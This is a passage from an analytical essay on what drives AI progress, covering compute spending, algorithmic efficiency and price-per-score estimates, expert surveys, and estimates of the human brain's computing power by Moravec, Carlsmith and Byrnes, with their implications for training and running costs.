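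They also describe a spending boom. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would multiply spending and run length more than 300,000-fold in a decade, so that rate cannot have lasted long and cannot continue for long. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) relates measures of AI research output to computing resources, and its model quantifies the older idea that Moore's law has been the main driver of AI progress. The two findings are compatible if budgets used to grow much more slowly, since cheaper hardware would then have supplied most of the growth in compute.

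### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to compare the cost of the same result at two dates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* reports that training a system to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost therefore fell 200-fold in four years, or 3.8-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 to remove the yearly effect of cheaper hardware leaves a 2.7-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, which gives a 2.3-fold annual gain by the same calculation. Both cases are well known because the savings were large, so they may overstate the usual rate.

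A regression uses many models at once. In its simplest form, it fits this equation to their scores:

score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × years

Here b is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute, and c is the number gained from a year of better methods at the same compute. A year of better methods therefore adds as many points as multiplying compute by 10^(c/b). Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a more elaborate equation to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy fell about threefold a year.

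Later estimates are higher and much less precise. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate of algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress. That same month, the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year.

Much of this spread arises because newer models are usually also bigger, which makes b and c hard to tell apart. Suppose frontier models gain 12 points a year on some scale while their training compute grows fivefold. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, the fivefold increase accounts for 7 of the 12, and the remaining 5 imply that algorithms improve 3.2-fold a year. If ten times the compute adds 8 points, the implied improvement is 6.3-fold, and if it adds 6 points, 20-fold. All three fit the frontier models equally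 well. Only models that depart from the trend, such as small recent ones and large old ones, can show which is right, and there are fewer of those.

But small recent models complicate the regression, because a developer can train one on a larger model's output (distillation), and the regression counts only the small model's compute. MIRI's estimate concerns this kind of catching up, in which a later developer reproduces a capability that someone else has already reached. It makes sense for catching up to be faster than advancing the frontier with new methods. The catch-up rate is the better guide to how soon an existing capability becomes cheap to reproduce, but it would exaggerate how fast the best models improve.

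All of these estimates, like *GATE*, reduce algorithmic progress to one number. Epoch notes, as a limitation of the model, that improvements may vary with the amount of compute. A method that greatly reduces the compute needed for a huge training run might not reduce it at all for a small one. Researchers can test this directly by training models of several sizes with both old and new methods.

### The price of a fixed score

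AI companies are secretive about training compute but have to publish their prices, so researchers can use prices instead. *The Price of Progress* combines the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark with the lowest price any provider charged for them, at dates between April 2024 and November 2025. The token count matters because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question.

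Gundlach and colleagues then fitted an equation much like the one for training:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The coefficient c gives the change in price at a constant score. The analysis focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a cost-conscious buyer would choose among these. The next table shows the factor by which the price fell each year, with 90 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

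| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | Too few models | Too few models |

The columns show the steps used to isolate the effect of algorithms. A company with a closed model can cut its price by accepting a lower profit, without any technical improvement. Anyone may run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware, and its price should fall mainly for technical reasons. This is why the estimated yearly price decline in mathematics drops from a factor of 11.7 to 4.7 when only open-weight models are counted. Dividing this by the yearly fall in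 hardware prices leaves about a threefold improvement a year from algorithms.

The hardware step mistakenly uses a 30 per cent annual fall in the cost of a given performance. The Epoch estimate it relies on is a 30 per cent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers cost by only 23 per cent. Correcting this raises the results from 3.2 and 3.3 to 3.5 and 3.6. Using the 49 per cent growth in performance per dollar that Epoch found for AI chips since 2023 gives 3.1 for both. The exact rate of hardware improvement hardly matters because hardware contributes so little to the overall fall.

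The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a fixed GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. They suggest this is because developers build many models for speed or for other tasks. If that plausible explanation is right, the threefold figure describes the models with the lowest prices for their scores, not the typical model. The rate also depends on the score, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest band and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

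The result also does not confirm the threefold estimate for training, even though the numbers match. A developer can train a small model for longer so that it performs as well as a larger one and costs less to run. The price per answer then falls without any saving in training, and may fall because the developer spent more on training.

The cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even as old capabilities got cheaper. *The Price of Progress* uses an example to show how both can happen. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA-Diamond, holding the price of a run constant cuts the yearly improvement roughly in half, so about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question. The effect was much smaller in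 mathematics and software.

### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026) looked at the market as a whole in *The Price of Intelligence* and found a much slower decline. Zhu linked 21,024 posted prices to a single capability scale, built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated how the price per token changed at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. A conventional index that follows each model's own price fell only 7 per cent a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model, but they often release a better one at a similar price.

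A 40 per cent annual fall in price means that a dollar buys 1.7 times as much each year. Dividing by 1.4 for cheaper hardware leaves a 1.2-fold gain for algorithms, competition and everything else. At the low end of Zhu's interval, cheaper hardware accounts for the whole fall in price. Part of the gap between this result and *The Price of Progress* comes from which prices each one measures. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gains far more than the average list price suggests. This does not explain the whole gap, because even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than prices in studies that track the cheapest model to reach a given score.

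The decline also came in bursts. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when companies released several cheap and capable models, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. GPU rental and memory prices were rising in early 2026, which may have discouraged price cuts, although the timing alone is not enough to establish this.

Most people care about the price of a finished task, which depends on the number of tokens as well as the price of each. Zhu could not establish that this price had fallen once quality was held constant. This is only weak evidence that the price stayed the same, because the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. Zhu also discusses a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's figures cover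 only 14 of the 87 models behind their cost frontier, too few to test it.

All estimates of this kind have a problem because test questions can leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks, the ranking of the models hardly changed. But under two of the three statistical methods, the yearly fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 to 0.51, which is large compared with the main estimate of 0.51. Regressions of scores on training compute have the same weakness, because leaked answers raise the scores of newer models, and the increase looks like better algorithms.

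### What AI researchers think hardware contributed

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told AI researchers that the cost of computing had fallen 20-fold in ten years and asked how much less AI progress there would have been if it had fallen only 5-fold, about half as far on a log scale. Similar questions asked them to imagine half as much algorithmic progress, work on training data, funding or researcher effort. Each person answered three of the five questions, so each question received 59 to 71 answers. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions. The table gives the median share of progress that respondents thought would have been lost.

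| Change over the past decade | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

These answers differ greatly from the shares in the decomposition. If cheaper hardware supplies 12 per cent of the growth in effective compute, halving that contribution on a log scale removes 6 per cent of the growth, whereas the median researcher in 2022 answered 60 per cent.

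Some of the difference comes from the questions. If the cost of compute falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a lab has a quarter of the compute for the same money by the end of the decade, while halving its funding leaves it with half. Even someone who thinks that only total compute matters should therefore give a higher answer to the hardware question. But having a quarter of the compute means losing only two doublings. The compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, or about 20 times in a decade, so the loss is only about a tenth of the doublings.

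Researchers may also have thought about indirect effects. Cheap GPUs let them try many ideas and find out which worked, and good results from large models persuaded investors to pay for larger ones. The first effect is counted under algorithms in a regression, and the second under spending in a decomposition, although neither might have happened without cheaper chips. The 12 per cent is therefore probably too low an estimate of how much progress would have been lost without them. Causation also runs the other way, since demand for AI helped to pay for better chips. Neither method can measure how much each cause depended on the others.

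The 2022 medians add up to 220 per cent, which makes some sense if each input is useless without the others, though they may also be careless guesses. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that slower hardware again had the largest estimated effect in the 2023 round of the survey. They concluded that the fairly even spread across the five inputs counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. But they also found a suspicious number of answers of 0 and 100 per cent, which suggested that some people had misunderstood the question. The 2016 wording could have influenced answers too, since it offered 75 per cent as a possible reply to the hardware question.

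Wording has large effects elsewhere in these surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business site, describes the latest round, for which AI Impacts questioned researchers in December 2024. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but the same chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to know how much compute their models use, were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

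### When spending can no longer outgrow the economy

Hardware's small share of AI progress depends on budgets growing several-fold a year. By Epoch's count, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at an annual rate. If that spending grew 3.6-fold a year, it would exceed world output, roughly $115 trillion, in less than five years. If it only doubled each year, it would reach 5 per cent of world output in about the same time.

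Developers can delay the limit in several ways. They can put more of their chips into a single training run or run it for longer, though a run that takes too long loses out to a rival who starts later with better chips. They can also shift computing capacity to AI from other uses. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* points out that the share of computing devoted to AI research cannot exceed 100%. Shifting capacity therefore cannot make up for a slowdown in Moore's law forever.

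If spending eventually grew only as fast as the world economy, at about 3 per cent a year, and runs stayed the same length, training compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 × 1.03, or 1.44, a year. Cheaper hardware would account for over 90 per cent of that growth. A tenfold increase in training compute would take more than six years, compared with about 17 months at the fivefold annual rate. If compute per dollar grew at only 24 per cent a year, roughly its long-run rate without one-off gains, the tenfold increase would take over nine years.

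Something between the two is more likely for the next decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the recent growth of training compute at 4.5-fold a year and guesses that it will average 2.5-fold over the next ten years, or about 10,000-fold in total. If hardware gets cheaper by 1.4-fold a year, it would supply a factor of 29, and higher spending and longer training runs would have to supply the remaining factor of 330. The 100,000 H100s used for a frontier model in 2024 cost around $3 billion, so if spending supplied that whole factor, the chips for one training system would cost about a trillion dollars. The world economy could afford that, but investors would have to expect an enormous return.

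*GATE* models how spending on AI depends on what AI earns. In the model, automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Spending could then keep rising quickly because the economy would be growing faster. Rapid expansion costs more in the model because factories and data centres take time to build. Users can also add uncertainty about the returns, which should reduce investment. AI could therefore raise the limit on spending well above what today's economy allows, but only after it had automated a good deal of work.

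Slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a lab whose compute grows 1.44-fold a year may not be able to keep improving its algorithms threefold a year. If it could, its effective compute would grow 4.3-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If algorithmic gains fell to twofold, effective compute would grow 2.9-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that labs publish how much compute they spend on experiments, which would help show how much a compute shortage slows research.

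## Estimates based on the human brain

The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts. A computer that performed as many useful operations per second as a brain would have enough processing power to do the same work. Better software might need less, so the brain's processing power is an upper bound on what a computer needs. This is the oldest argument that existing hardware is enough for advanced AI. It covers only the processing power needed to run a system, not what it takes to discover how to build one.

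### Old computers and missing ideas

John McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist who gave AI its name, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". AI laboratories of the late 1970s mostly used the PDP-10, which ran just under a million instructions per second, about a billionth of an H100's peak rate.

McCarthy reasoned that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match people at a task, its designers do not understand how people do it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. McCarthy expected better-designed programs to play at a human level with far less computation. He called the poor play of computers at the board game Go a "scandalous weakness" that research would overcome. Researchers overcame it within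 a decade, but partly by using enormous amounts of computation to train programs. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, learned from about five million games against itself.

McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than faster hardware, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher whom McCarthy had supervised, disagreed early on. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s the PDP-10 was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time.

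*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) quotes an even stronger claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

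Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, found no written justification for this. Real-time vision needs at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than a 286 can do. The chip can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes doubts that this could hold enough knowledge. Home computers in 1995 typically had no more memory than that, so the same doubt applies to them. Nobody can test a claim about ideal software before someone writes it, whereas comparisons with the brain at least start from something measurable.

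### Moravec: scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few parts of the nervous system whose job engineers have reproduced. It detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reports that robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each such detection. He then scaled up by volume, taking the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina:

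retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

brain: 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The weak step is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is at least 30,000 times as large. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a much lower estimate. Moravec's figures are 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would bring the estimate down to 10¹². He had scaled by neurons in the 1980s and got 10¹³, but switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

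Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² ordinary instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes finds this plausible, because a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can probably play at that level, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. Repeating Moravec's check with such a program would give a much lower estimate for the brain.

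In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, compared the computation used by systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text with the share of the brain that might do similar work. He concluded that a machine with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s probably exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. His result depends on a judgement about how much of a brain region's work these systems reproduce. A region that processes images, for example, does more than name the objects in them.

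### Carlsmith: four methods

The most thorough review is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He calls Moravec's kind of comparison the functional method and gives it less weight than a count of the brain's signals, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

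That count is his mechanistic method. When a neuron is active enough, it sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, which crosses synapses and makes other neurons more or less likely to fire. The method multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes per second, and then by the arithmetic needed to reproduce the effect of one spike at one synapse:

spikes through synapses = (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second

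processing power = (10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The low end assumes that one multiplication or addition captures what matters about a spike's arrival. The high end allows for some of the chemistry and for processing inside the receiving cell.

Carlsmith's limit method uses Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for erasing a bit. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most:

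20 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × ln 2) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The real figure is probably far lower, because a typical spike in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses tens of billions of times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and some of that energy carries the signal from one place to another. Carlsmith's last method infers computation from how much information the brain's parts can exchange, but he discusses it only briefly and had not checked the published estimates.

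Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision. However, his estimate assumes enough memory and bandwidth to use the arithmetic units fully, so he warns against applying it directly to any particular computer. He is also not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him tended to favour low estimates.

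### Byrnes: one gaming card

Byrnes argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. He starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and lowers its inputs. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses, because the higher figure seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from generous rounding. He thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than one, and is comfortable with one FLOP per spike at each synapse. These inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

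Byrnes then divides the estimate by perhaps another 100, a number he doesn't claim to justify, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not need to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly with far less work than it would take to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In December 2025 he added the example of a programmer who tried to reproduce a 1990 Super Nintendo console perfectly and struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, even though the computer was about 1,000 times faster than the console. Less exact programs had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

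With that factor, the requirement would be 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, which a modern CPU can perform. Byrnes's main claim is more cautious. He gives a 75 per cent chance that a human-level AI could run at human speed on one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. By human-level he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows about three years to make the software efficient once people know how to build it.

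At the time, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI that matches people on a less demanding test. Byrnes suspects they were imagining larger versions of existing language models, whereas he expects an entirely different method. He repeats this expectation in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and guesses that such a method could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with 0 to 30 person-years of research. So the hardware that today's language models need is only indirect evidence about his claim.

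### Sparse activity, memory and hidden computation

Most pairs of neurons are not connected, and most synapses are inactive at any moment. GPUs reach their peak speed only on dense matrices, where every entry is used in the calculation. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a GPU would need to represent about ten times as many connections as the brain has, most of them zeros, and update them 100 times a second. That comes to 10¹⁵ connections × 100 updates per second, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's bound.

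Byrnes replies that software need not copy the brain connection by connection. For example, if the brain represents something as a scattered pattern of active neurons, a program could use a serial number instead. This is a good argument against assuming that a simulation is necessary, but it doesn't show how much compute a program could save, because nobody knows what most of the brain's neurons compute.

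Memory is a harder problem. A GPU simulating a single brain would have to fetch the strength of each connection every time it used that connection. The same commenter estimated that this would require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, or 100 times the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth. Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated that the connections would take up 68 terabytes at one byte each. An RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes. It would take 850 H100s to hold all the connections, costing about $22 million at $26,000 each.

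Byrnes thinks a human-level AI could do with much less memory because people know far less than their synapses could record. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, and that GPT-3, which might compress to 100 gigabytes, holds about 100 times as much of it as any person. That leaves one gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and ten for the whole. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate:

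100 × 25 × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 7.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 10 GB

An RTX 4090 can read ten gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes also notes that people often need a hint before they remember something. This suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment, so a computer would not have to read it all.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says this hardly affects his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes is four times what the card holds. Some of the knowledge would have to be stored in slower memory, so his claim now depends on most of that knowledge not being in use at any given time.

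He also conceded that learning may take much more memory than storing the finished knowledge, because the learner has to keep track of many possibilities that turn out to be wrong. He expects a running system to need this extra memory less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet he also considers it critical that a real AGI keeps learning while it works, and the estimate of one gaming card seems most likely to fail on this point.

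Critics also suggest that the brain uses so many synapses to save computation, so a compact program would need more arithmetic. Byrnes answers by comparing a human thought with one step of running and updating GPT-3. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it performs 3 × 10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds, his guess at how long a thought takes. He puts the GPT-3 step at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. The usual rule of six operations per parameter gives closer to 10¹², or about a third as much. Either way, being compact does not seem to make GPT-3 need much more arithmetic, if one of its steps is worth as much as a human thought.

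A neuron may also do much more than add up its inputs. Carlsmith lists chemicals that spread between cells, direct electrical links, and glia, brain cells that researchers long thought only supported neurons. If each spike at each synapse took 10,000 FLOP to reproduce, his range would rise to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Byrnes replies that a transistor also has complicated physics but acts as a simple switch, and he cites a model in which part of a neuron's processing amounts to simple logic.

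Experts disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want to be shown that it can safely be ignored.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that researchers can have enough computing power to simulate a nervous system and still be unable to do it. Its 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections were mapped by 1986. At Carlsmith's highest rates, one spike a second and 100 FLOP per spike, simulating them would take 700,000 FLOP/s. This figure is crude because worm neurons mostly do not spike as human ones do, but even a thousand times as much would be trivial for a modern computer. Nobody has yet built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. Researchers don't know enough about how the neurons work, so for the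 worm, McCarthy's view of what is missing looks right.

### The computation in a lifetime of learning

A person learns with the same brain that does the thinking, so the estimates also give a figure for training. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 30 years of life comes to:

10¹⁵ × 30 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would do this in about a month. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1.6 million. Using Byrnes's bound of 10¹⁴, it would cost a tenth as much.

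The largest published estimate for a training run is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. That is about 500 times the estimated computation of a human brain over a lifetime. If someone knew a learning method as efficient as the brain's, thousands of organisations could afford the computation to train a system with it, so a shortage of hardware would not stop them.

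This does not mean that anyone is close to finding that method. Developers have already used hundreds of lifetimes' worth of computation to train a single model. Such models know far more facts than any person but need far more examples to learn them. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that GPT-3 trained on nearly 1,000 times as much language as a person encounters, and used 30 to 300 times as much computation as the brain's language areas do in about 30 years. The brain may also perform more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or begin life with useful structure that a neural network has to learn.

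Raising someone to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. Some people explain the difference by saying that a brain-sized system would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before then. Byrnes thinks this is at most part of the explanation. If an AI could match the human ratio, the hardware that runs it could also train it, though a single machine working at human speed would take 20 years.

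Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of this kind in a 2020 report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Her lowest reference point, or anchor, was a human lifetime. Her highest was evolution, which assumes that developers might have to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. She estimated that all nervous systems performed roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP over about a billion years, 10¹⁷ times as much as in a human lifetime.

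No plausible improvement in ordinary chips would make the 10⁴¹ operations in the evolution estimate affordable. At the central estimate of the energy limit for CMOS, a dollar of electricity buys about 10²² operations, so 10⁴¹ would cost 10¹⁹ dollars, or nearly 90,000 years of world output. But evolution is a poor guide to how much computation researchers need. It selected for survival, while researchers can aim directly at intelligence, and most of the animals in the total contributed nothing to the human brain. Cotra gave most weight to intermediate estimates, based on using known methods to train a neural network about the size of a brain.

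In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) objects to all of these anchors. He argues that the computation AI needs depends on how much its developers understand, and that almost nothing is known about this relationship. This is a strong objection to using a brain estimate to predict a date, but a much weaker one to using it as an upper bound, because better understanding can only lower the requirement. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, points out in the comments that the bound holds only if researchers can find a method as good as the brain's.

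### What a human-equivalent hour costs

In their 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten steps that must all succeed before AI can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a person. They multiplied the probabilities of these steps and got 0.4 per cent. They gave the lowest probability, 16 per cent, to the step in which the computing needed to run an AI equivalent to one person would cost less than $25 an hour.

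The table uses rental prices to recompute that cost for each estimate of the brain's computing power. It assumes that H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak, and shows the cost at both the contract price of $2.35 an hour and the advertised on-demand price of $3.92.

| Processing power needed | Basis | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Moravec's estimate, Byrnes's upper bound | 0.25 | $0.59–$0.98 |
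| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Carlsmith's median, Drexler | 2.5 | $5.90–$9.80 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 250 | $590–$980 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | Level Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be exceeded | 2.5 million | $5.9–$9.8 million |

If Carlsmith's median is right, the hardware already costs less than half the threshold. If the figure is 10¹⁷ instead, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 24 to 39. That would take 9 to 11 years if compute per dollar grew at 41 per cent a year, and 15 to 17 years at 24 per cent. Even the slowest of these cases would reach the threshold just in time for 2043. A probability of 16 per cent therefore makes sense only for someone who expects the software to need much more computation than most brain estimates suggest, or who expects compute per dollar to grow very slowly.

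The first human-level systems could run inefficient software that uses far more computation than a brain. Memory could also keep the chips well below 40 per cent of their peak performance. But raising the probability of this step from 16 to 80 per cent would only increase the total from 0.4 to 2 per cent, so most of the pessimism comes from the other nine steps.

### Moravec's forecast, nearly 30 years on

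Moravec predicted in 1998 that 10¹⁴ instructions per second would be available for about $1,000 (roughly $2,000 in today's money) in the 2020s. The RTX 4090 went on sale in 2022 at $1,599 and performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so by that measure his prediction had nearly come true early in the decade. His 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech built one in 2004 for about $6 million.

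Moravec's 1998 forecast looks less accurate when judged by general-purpose speed. He distinguished this from specialised speed, and rated Deep Blue at only 10⁹ instructions per second for anything other than chess. A GPU is far more flexible than a chess chip, but it reaches its peak speed only on work it can do in parallel. A modern CPU performs about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of his target.

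Moravec's forecast was wrong about memory. He counted one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory to keep pace with speed because the two had always grown together, at about one megabyte for every million instructions per second. The RTX 4090 has one megabyte for about every 3,500 million instructions per second. At the September 2026 price of $24 a gigabyte, 100 terabytes of DRAM would cost $2.4 million, and it would have cost $435,000 even before most of the shortage. A $1,000 computer that meets Moravec's specification is still far away, unless Byrnes is right that the brain's knowledge fits in a thousandth of that memory.

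People also disagree about whether Moravec was forecasting hardware or AI itself. Yudkowsky considers Moravec's argument wrong. Christiano calls this uncharitable, since Moravec gave dates for affordable hardware and seemed to expect major effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030. The writer Gwern Branwen adds that Moravec thought serious research could begin once hardware was cheap, and that the software would come later. In 1998 Moravec expected machines to match people even at physical and social skills within another half century, or by about 2048.

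## Experiments that separate hardware from software

If good software arrives some time after the hardware that could run it, as Moravec expected, today's programs should do impressive things on computers built years earlier. Researchers can test this by keeping the task fixed and running a new program on an old machine, or an old program on a new one. Timing one program on both machines gives the hardware gain, and timing both programs on one machine gives the software gain.

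*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared programs written between 1996 and 2003, running on a computer from 2019, with programs written between 2016 and 2019, running on a Pentium III from 1999. Solving a SAT problem means determining whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. The problems had to be easy enough that the old programs and the old computer had a chance of finishing within 900 seconds.

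These experiments can only measure a speed-up on tasks that old programs could also do, which biases them against software. They also work best if a new program gains as much on an old machine as on a new one. Otherwise, the size of the software gain depends on which machine the researcher chooses.

### Linear programming: 43 million times faster

Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make with the labour and materials it has. Optimisation expert Martin Grötschel observed that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms, which multiply to a 43-million-fold speedup. *Algorithms Rule Performance*, by brianpeiris, quotes a 2010 report by the US President's science advisers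 that cites Grötschel.

Only the software half of this split seems to have been measured. Slides from Gurobi (2017), a company that sells optimisation software, list solution times for what appears to be the same production-planning model, with 1.6 million variables. Three versions of the program CPLEX solved it on the same type of processor, a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a 43,500-fold improvement overall. The 82 years given for 1988 equals 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000, so someone probably calculated it by assuming a thousandfold hardware gain.

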